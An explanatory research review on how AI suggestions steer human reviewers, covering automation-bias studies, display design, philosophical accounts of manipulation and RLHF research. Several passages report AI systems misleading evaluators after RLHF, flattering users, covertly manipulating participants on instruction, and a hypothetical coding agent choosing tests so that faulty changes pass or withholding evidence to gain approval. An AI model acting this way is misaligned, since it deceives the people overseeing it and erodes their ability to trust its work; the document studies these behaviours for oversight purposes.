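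The researchers also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. This may not show severe under-reliance, because the count probably includes people whose first answer was already right. The cadets saw about 1,180 easy pictures, and about 44% came with AI advice. That makes about 520, close to the 516 trials in the analysis, so the analysis must include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected right advice.

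### Good advice that people ignore

Better evidence of under-reliance comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of their 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access could have scored much higher by copying its answers. Distrust may not be the only reason they didn't. They had to decide what to ask, and some may have asked questions that led the model to give worse answers.

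*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects as Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

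People and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments where people were better also differed in many other ways from those where the AI was better.

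Steering alone can't make a reviewer with an AI less accurate than the AI by itself, because a reviewer who copied every answer would match it. Reviewers do worse than the AI only if they reject its right answers more often than they correct its wrong ones, as the physicians did in the study by Chanda and colleagues. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians corrected 31 of its errors but ended up wrong in 67 decisions where it was right, which left them with 608 right answers. They relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

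A hospital that re-examined every disagreement would still have found those 31 errors, and 67 false alarms. The pair's accuracy is the right measure only when the reviewer makes the final decision.

The averages from the 106 experiments may slightly overstate how well human–AI pairs do when the task is checking AI output. The pairs did worst on decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, as they do in most reviewing. On creative tasks such as writing, the pairs did somewhat better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), although this could be due to chance.

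### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

Experience usually makes people harder to move, as it did in the mammogram and aneurysm studies and the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. But people who resist bad advice may resist good advice too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The specialists may have ignored useful suggestions, or the suggestions may have added nothing to what they already knew.

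In the pathology experiment, experts who felt sure of an estimate when working alone relied slightly less on the AI afterwards, but those who felt sure while using the AI relied on it more. The second result is hard to interpret, because seeing an AI agree with them can make people more confident. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale once experts could see the AI's figures. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's answer may therefore reflect only that the two agree.

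Time pressure increased reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. Harmful reversals were no more common, with 19 in each condition, but those made under time pressure missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. A countdown on each image also poorly imitates a long day with too many samples. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and in some studies people in a hurry relied on automation less.

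Reviewers are also more likely to defer when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An answer can be hard to check because of the task or because of the working conditions. For example, a pathologist could check an AI's cell percentage by counting cells, but not with only ten seconds to do it. Similarly, people in the German benefit survey accepted a false reminder more often when the true dates were harder to remember.

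A more accurate AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Checking a reliable assistant less is often sensible, since attention is limited, but these recruiters checked too little.

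None of these factors fully explains why the results differ so much. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) note that studies contradict one another even on whether experts show automation bias in tasks with a similar degree of automation, and they blame poor task descriptions. If researchers don't report what participants knew and what they had to decide, readers can't tell why one group followed the AI and another didn't.

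### When several reviewers read the same critique

An AI suggestion can affect how much reviewers disagree, as well as how accurate they are. Scientific journals and conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because different reviewers notice different things. Suppose four reviewers working alone would rate a paper 3, 6, 6 and 8, but after reading the same AI critique they rate it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average falls only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrinks from five points to one. Seeing a 3 and an 8 would have given an editor a reason to find out what the reviewers disagreed about, but the new ratings show almost no disagreement.

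These ratings are invented, but Schroeder and colleagues found similar convergence among annotators who saw the same suggested labels. In peer review, there would be no way to tell which set of ratings was better. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that nobody can establish a paper's novelty or importance with certainty at the time of review. They also warn that an early judgment may anchor later ones and may begin to influence the decision before anyone corrects it. An AI critique that every reviewer reads first would be such a judgment.

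### How much applies to current AI

Studies that compare the same people's work with and without AI give a rough range for the size of the effect. On items where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 40 points among inexperienced readers of brain scans and by 18 among dermatology physicians. It fell by about 10 points at most among lung pathologists, and didn't fall at all among the most experienced readers of brain scans. A loss of 0 to 20 points therefore seems a reasonable guess for experienced professionals who can check the answer themselves. Novices could lose much more. People who check AI output for a living but know less than the AI about its subject may be closer to the novices, though few of these experiments tested such people.

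Most of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate the strongest language models, and many used programs that could only sort items into categories. Overall, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but Recchia and colleagues note that this loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have been a sign that newer AI worked better with people.

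The most recent evidence points the other way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined only generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), fits the pattern. AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

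Results from simulated AI are harder to apply to real work. Researchers who plant errors need enough of them to measure a response, so the AI in their experiments is often wrong in a third or half of cases, which may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. But planted errors may be more persuasive than real ones if researchers write them to look plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language may worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

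Doctors seem to miss planted errors with newer models too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the advice with ratings of its likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The physicians without ratings could therefore have done better, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the wrong advice lowered their scores.

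As AI gets more accurate, steering should spoil fewer answers, but reviewers will also have fewer errors to learn from. The AI in the dermatology study was wrong 12.5% of the time, and its wrong answers led the physicians to give 23 fewer right answers per 1,000 decisions. If an AI were wrong only 2% of the time and the physicians responded to its errors in the same way, they would give about four fewer. They would catch about seven of its 20 errors, compared with about ten if they worked alone. If they became less careful as the AI improved, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, they might catch none. Missing those seven errors too would lower overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

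## When does steering amount to manipulation?

The AI that moved pathologists' judgments across the 25% line had no stake in the answer. It steered them, but few people would say it manipulated them. Calling something manipulation is usually an accusation, and implies that the influence was unfair as well as strong. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence unfair, but most of their accounts would cover the following case.

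### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion made software that kept patients' records and showed doctors alerts suggesting steps in a patient's care. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and it promised a good return on the investment. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

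The civil settlement also covered 13 other alleged arrangements with drug companies. The department alleged that the companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them, and in some cases wrote the text. Doctors wrote "numerous" prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019. The announcement doesn't estimate how many they would have written anyway, so we can't tell from it how strongly the alerts steered them. The criminal charges concerned the payments, and prosecutors did not need to prove that an alert had misled any particular doctor.

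### What makes influence manipulative

In an influential definition, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Practice Fusion's alert fits this definition because doctors could see the alert but not who had paid for it.

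Open pressure is harder to explain if manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that many people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, though the teenager hides nothing. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that the parent knows about the pressure and can weigh it like anything else. That reply is harder to apply to a reviewer who sees a field marked "AI suggestion: accurate". The reviewer knows about the suggestion, and may even know about anchoring, but can't tell how far it has moved their own judgment. Whether this influence is hidden depends on whether the reviewer has to be unaware of the suggestion itself or just of how much it affected them.

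Another answer is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this definition covers very little, since even Practice Fusion's doctors presumably thought before prescribing. If bypassing reason means any influence other than facts and arguments, the definition is too broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview doesn't show how they usually look, but neither is obviously manipulative.

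A surgeon who says an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% death rate, is a borderline case. Some philosophers defend the surgeon on the grounds that any wording will push the patient one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a review tool has to list the possible answers in some order, but that doesn't justify putting the most profitable one first.

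The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and fear should fit the danger. On this account, an alert that drew a doctor's attention to a patient's pain and away from the risk of addiction could be manipulative even if every word were accurate.

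In Noggle's version, the manipulator must think the resulting belief or emotion is faulty, so an adviser who sincerely gives bad advice is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers ask whether the belief or emotion is actually faulty, which brings honest mistakes much closer to manipulation. The strawberry assistant is a hard case for both views because its figure of 58.8 mg may have been misleadingly precise, but nobody meant to mislead the rater. Peer pressure is another hard case because it may not involve any false belief. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to include getting people to act against their better judgment. This would cover a reviewer who doubts an output but approves it because the software keeps prompting for approval.

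Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, considered manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They describe four features that a definition might use, each with its own difficulties:

| Feature | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people earns the system more reward in training | A system may not act on an incentive, or may copy manipulative text without having one |
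| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Asking people whether they noticed may prompt them to say "yes" |
| Harm | People are worse off than they would have been otherwise | Someone has to decide which changes are bad |

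Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They don't consider all intentional influence manipulative, because some systems exist to influence people. For example, a program that chooses the order of a student's math exercises would be useless if it left the student's beliefs about math unchanged.

### Tests for a suggestion

An organisation choosing a review tool has to decide before philosophers agree on what manipulation is, but it can use their accounts to ask practical questions about the tool's suggestions.

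One test for manipulation is whether a suggestion would still work if reviewers knew its method and purpose. Many doctors would presumably have ignored the pain alert if it had ended with "An opioid company's marketing department paid for this message." A relevant quotation from the patient's record is just as useful after the doctor learns why it is there. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this test experimentally by using an interface to expose a chatbot's manipulative tactics and measuring whether users' beliefs still shift. But a suggestion can still work after disclosure and be unfair, as when the wheel of fortune moved people's estimates even though they had watched it spin.

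It also matters whether a summary includes a finding because it bears on the question or because it favors an answer. Every useful summary leaves things out, so selection alone is not a problem. The query rules' ban on selective indicators rests on this difference. Evidence can be selected for its effect without anyone planning it. If a vendor tries ten screen layouts and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate, it has chosen the layout for its effect on reviewers, even if nobody looked at which facts that layout left out.

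A source that gains from one answer deserves more suspicion, but the gain doesn't prove that the suggestion is unfair. A hospital can earn more from a correct diagnosis, and a tool with no financial interest can mislead by accident. With AI, the developer, the organisation that pays for the tool and any sponsor may all have interests of their own, so it isn't enough to ask what the model gains.

The most useful question may be whether the same evidence would have appeared if it had pointed the other way. The answer is usually a guess when a person chose the evidence, but an auditor can test software directly. For the pneumonia patient whose oxygen saturation had risen to 93% by the second reading, the auditor can copy the record, change that reading to 85%, and run the tool on both versions. If the tool lists the second reading only when it is low, it may be choosing findings by the answer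 they support.

One pair of records is weak evidence because a language model's output can vary from run to run. Suppose the auditor repeats the comparison on 100 records, and the tool lists the later oxygen reading in 90 of the altered versions but only 50 of the originals. Doctors who relied on the tool would miss half of the reassuring readings and a tenth of the worrying ones. Some imbalance can be reasonable. An emergency alert, for example, should mention danger more readily than good news. The comparison is fairest when a finding would matter to the answer whether it was reassuring or worrying, as the later oxygen reading does here.

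### True evidence and a rational judge

Evidence can steer a reader even if every statement is true, the reader is rational, and nothing is secret. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants only to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

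Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and a share x of the innocent ones. The chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5 (the model assumes that she convicts when the odds are even). This requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3, so x can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor therefore chooses an investigation that incriminates exactly 3/7 of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

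| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Report incriminates, judge convicts | 30 | 30 |
| Report clears, judge acquits | 0 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. She is right about those 30 and about the 40 innocent people she acquits, or 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without reading any reports. The prosecutor has raised the number of convictions from 0 to 60 without making the judge's decisions any more accurate.

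The prosecutor can incriminate only so many innocent people before the judge stops convicting. If the investigation incriminated half of the innocent, 35 innocent people would join the 30 guilty ones. An incriminated defendant would have only a 46% chance of being guilty, and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone. The reports do contain information, even though it doesn't improve her verdicts. They clear 40 people with certainty, so a second investigator would only need to look at the other 60.

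A judge who demanded more certainty would get better evidence. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, the same calculation limits x to at most 1/21. The prosecutor can then incriminate only about 3 of the 70 innocent people, and the judge is right about 97% of the time. A strict reviewer can force a biased source to be more informative if the reviewer knows how the source gathers its evidence, but real reviewers seldom know this as precisely as the judge does.

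The example is awkward for several of the accounts above. The prosecutor hides nothing from the judge, who reasons correctly and has no false beliefs. He would even pass the test of reversed evidence, because he has to report whatever he finds. But he fails on selection and interest, because he chose an investigation that would produce the most convictions. An auditor who examines only how a tool reports its results would miss this, so auditors should also ask who chose which checks to run.

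A coding agent that tests its own work is in a similar position. Suppose only 30% of its changes are correct, and it chooses tests that all of the correct changes and 3/7 of the faulty ones pass. If it reports every result honestly, a reviewer who approves whatever passes will approve 60 of every 100 changes, half of them faulty. If most of its changes were good and the reviewer approved them by default, supplying evidence could only lose the agent approvals, so an agent that sought only approval would do best to give the reviewer no useful information.

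### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Unlike the prosecutor, who wants convictions, an AI system may not want anything in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical software that tries out different screens and keeps those that lead to more purchases. The software could end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

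If manipulation requires intent, the software can't manipulate anyone, however harmful its tricks are. But people can seem manipulative without a conscious plan. Young children do, and the philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant gifts make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, relaxes the requirement of intent. He argues that manipulation is influence exerted without regard for whether it shows people reasons for what they are being led to do. A designer can be careless in this way and, on some readings, so can a system.

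Carroll and colleagues keep the word "intent" but define it by the system's behaviour, so they don't have to decide whether the system has a mind. They also insist that designers remain responsible for what it does. Klenk's account is probably easier for an organisation that buys review tools to apply. The organisation can ask whether the developer measured reviewers' accuracy with the tool, or only how often they accepted its suggestions.

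### Training that rewards persuasion

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both get the same reward. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that this training gives a model an incentive to get approval by any means, which could include manipulation.

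In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs from each model before and after RLHF, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

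| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve more outputs but barely made them more accurate. On the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The programming result resembles the prosecutor example because training had rewarded programs for passing a few easy checks like those the students tended to run.

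Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment had serious flaws. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that assigned rewards never saw the passages. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy in the version trained on general preferences, instead of stagnating, rose from 49% to 72%.

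The critics did not repeat the tests with people, and they reran only one of the three versions. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, but the critique casts doubt on whether normal training would have produced such misleading outputs. The programming task had milder flaws, such as cutting short about a third of the problem descriptions, but it rewarded the model for passing only two simple tests, which few developers would do. Wen and colleagues' figures are better evidence of what can happen when training rewards the wrong thing than of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

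Chandna and colleagues accept that models can learn to mislead users when developers optimise for user feedback, and say that this has happened in deployed products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. An assistant that agrees too readily is a poor source of second opinions because it may well confirm a reviewer's mistaken judgment.

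*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which training makes a model more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong. This happens if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers that earn high rewards. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 possible answers endorse a user's mistake, but 5 of the 10 best-rewarded answers do. Training that favors those ten will push the share of sycophantic answers from 30% toward 50%, whether or not anyone wanted a flattering model.

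*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) by 4.1%. The rise in paltering is modest, but a reviewer who checks each statement separately would have trouble catching paltering.

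These results concern what models write. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also measured the effect on people, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to promote one side without revealing this aim. In one version, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that also favored one side, so the comparison shows what the conversation added to one-sided information.

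The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A developer therefore can't assume that a tool with fewer manipulative phrases will steer reviewers less. However, the researchers had given the model its hidden aim, so the experiment shows what a model can do when asked, but not how often ordinary training leads to the same behavior. The participants were also forming their own opinions rather than checking an AI's work.

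### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

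Akbulut and colleagues use a broader definition than the Act. They count an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails, partly because developers can observe a model's tactics before release but not the consequences. They also point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

Most biased suggestions to reviewers probably fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. A pre-filled label can anchor an annotator even if nobody designed it to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the draft law, uses intent to distinguish systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so systematically. Even a systematic bias may not impair a reviewer's ability to decide if the evidence is on the same screen. And a wrong theme on an interview excerpt, or a wrong emissions figure in a dataset, would rarely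 cause significant harm by itself. The Act addresses ordinary over-reliance through its rules on human oversight.

An AI version of Practice Fusion's pain alert would be a stronger candidate for manipulation. A sponsor would have shaped the advice for profit, doctors would not know about the sponsor, and patients could become addicted to opioids. The harm would count even though it fell on patients rather than the doctors who saw the alert. But a regulator would still need evidence that the alert had changed doctors' decisions or was designed to, and a count of the prescriptions that followed it would not be enough.

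## Should the reviewer see the AI's verdict, its reasons or only the evidence?

Even an organisation with no stake in the answer has to decide how much of the AI's work to show the reviewer. In their fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine displays on the same sentences. They drew 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The accuracy figures given earlier, 87.7% for the AI and 75.1% for individual unaided raters, are based on these majority verdicts.

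### Giving people the sentences the AI was unsure about

The researchers first divided the work by the AI's confidence. They kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and had people decide the rest by majority vote, which came to 280 sentences, about one in seven. People were more accurate than the AI on these sentences (71.3% against 60.5%), so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

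This division of labour also changes the kind of help people need. The AI's verdict is wrong on four in ten of the 280 sentences, but the web pages it found may still be useful. A display that leads with the verdict shows reviewers the least reliable part of the AI's work first.

### Nine displays compared

In the next round, Jain and colleagues split participants into ten groups of about 72 people each. Everyone could search the web. One group had no other help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows, for three of the groups, how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences.

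| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% as the overall accuracy of unaided raters, but 67.3% fits the other two columns.

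Raters' overall accuracy rose significantly only when the AI showed them evidence without its reasoning or verdict. This improved their accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more where the AI was right, but reduced accuracy so much where it was wrong that the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Raters also did significantly worse on the AI's errors when they saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasons, though not when they saw the verdict alone. Search results without selected quotations made little difference.

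The problem arose even though the display said in several places that its contents could be misleading, and labelled each verdict as a prediction that could be incorrect. In a further test, it persisted when raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters did better on the AI's errors with this bonus than without it (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw the verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse on those errors than unaided raters with the same bonus.

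The case for evidence-only assistance is weaker than the table suggests. If none of the nine displays had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one passing the usual significance test. Overall accuracy was also not significantly higher with evidence alone than with the verdict and reasoning. The finding that verdicts with reasoning make people miss the AI's errors is much firmer. It agrees with Benk and Miller's experiment, in which tools for exploring evidence without a recommendation did not significantly shift people's criterion.

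### What happened when the raters had practised

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence-only test and let everyone from the earlier rounds take part. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided raters.

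Some of that improvement probably came from practice. In a third round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The combined system reached 90.3% when these practised raters worked alone and 90.5% when they saw evidence, a negligible difference, presumably because they had learned to find good sources themselves. The fullest display, with verdict, reasoning and confidence score, now lowered individual accuracy across the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

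A company that tested its review tool on new staff could therefore keep using a display long after it stopped helping. Showing only the evidence is the safer choice here because it did not make people perform worse once it stopped being useful.

### Explanations that argue for the answer

The choice is different when a reviewer has to check an answer against a long document, because all the evidence is available but takes time to read. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people articles about threatened animals and facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The two middle columns below are estimates based on the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

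| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 91% | about 74% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | about 84% | about 81% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | about 98% | about 40% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanations roughly halved the catch rate. They also made people trust the AI that had extracted the facts, although those who saw the explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

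The test's design made explanations less useful than they could have been. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The model objected to some wrong answers anyway. It would have objected more often if it had been free to disagree, and people would probably have caught more errors. Still, many products ask a model to explain an answer it has just given, which invites the same kind of one-sided defence.

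Explanations did less harm when people could open the sources themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight claims with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Across all groups, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates. But explanations made people less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them.

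The experiment suggests that a summary partly replaces the reading it is supposed to support. That is harmless if the summary is accurate, and some participants said they had spotted the AI's mistakes by comparing the summary with the documents. Every group could open the documents, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence protected people from the explanations. There were also only eight claims, and the AI misjudged four of them, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do.

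Showing people the AI's reasoning step by step doesn't guarantee that they'll use it well either. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI whose intermediate steps they could see. Averaged across versions of the task, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score should help reviewers know when to be careful. This works only if the score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and reviewers respond to it sensibly.

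The DeepMind scores met the first condition, since the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher, but they did not meet the second. The display described a score of 65% as "low", so raters who were shown scores must have seen a low one on all 280 sentences. Those who saw it beside the verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse on the AI's errors than unaided raters. The same scores had been very useful earlier for deciding which sentences people should judge.

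Warren and colleagues found that people respond to an AI's certainty score even when it is uninformative. The researchers chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet people used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Participants could not have known that the scores were uninformative, and following them would have been reasonable with a well-designed system.

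Confidence scores can be just as uninformative in real systems. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge whether the AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Across three sets of conversations, its right answers were no more likely to have high confidence scores than its wrong ones. The researchers tried 19 ways of calculating confidence and several ways of correcting it, and none did noticeably better than chance. An organisation that sent people only the low-confidence cases would therefore miss many of the model's mistakes in detecting deception, where human oversight matters a great deal.

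### Arguments for both answers

If one argument steers people, an argument for the opposite answer might cancel the effect. This is part of the thinking behind debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version in their first study. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned the AI model GPT-3.5 and gave a final answer. Half of them read arguments by GPT-4 for both options before questioning GPT-3.5. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 got three of the four questions right, and participants knew it was usually right.

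Reading both arguments made people defer less. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer grew about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who had not read the arguments. Someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would end up at 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. People who had read both arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

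This brought no clear overall gain. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance, and copying the model would have given 75%. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. The model was usually right, so people who confidently followed it scored well.

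Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although GPT-3.5 had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the model's replies supported the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. If a model's wrong answers were consistent with one another, a questioner would have far fewer clues to its errors.

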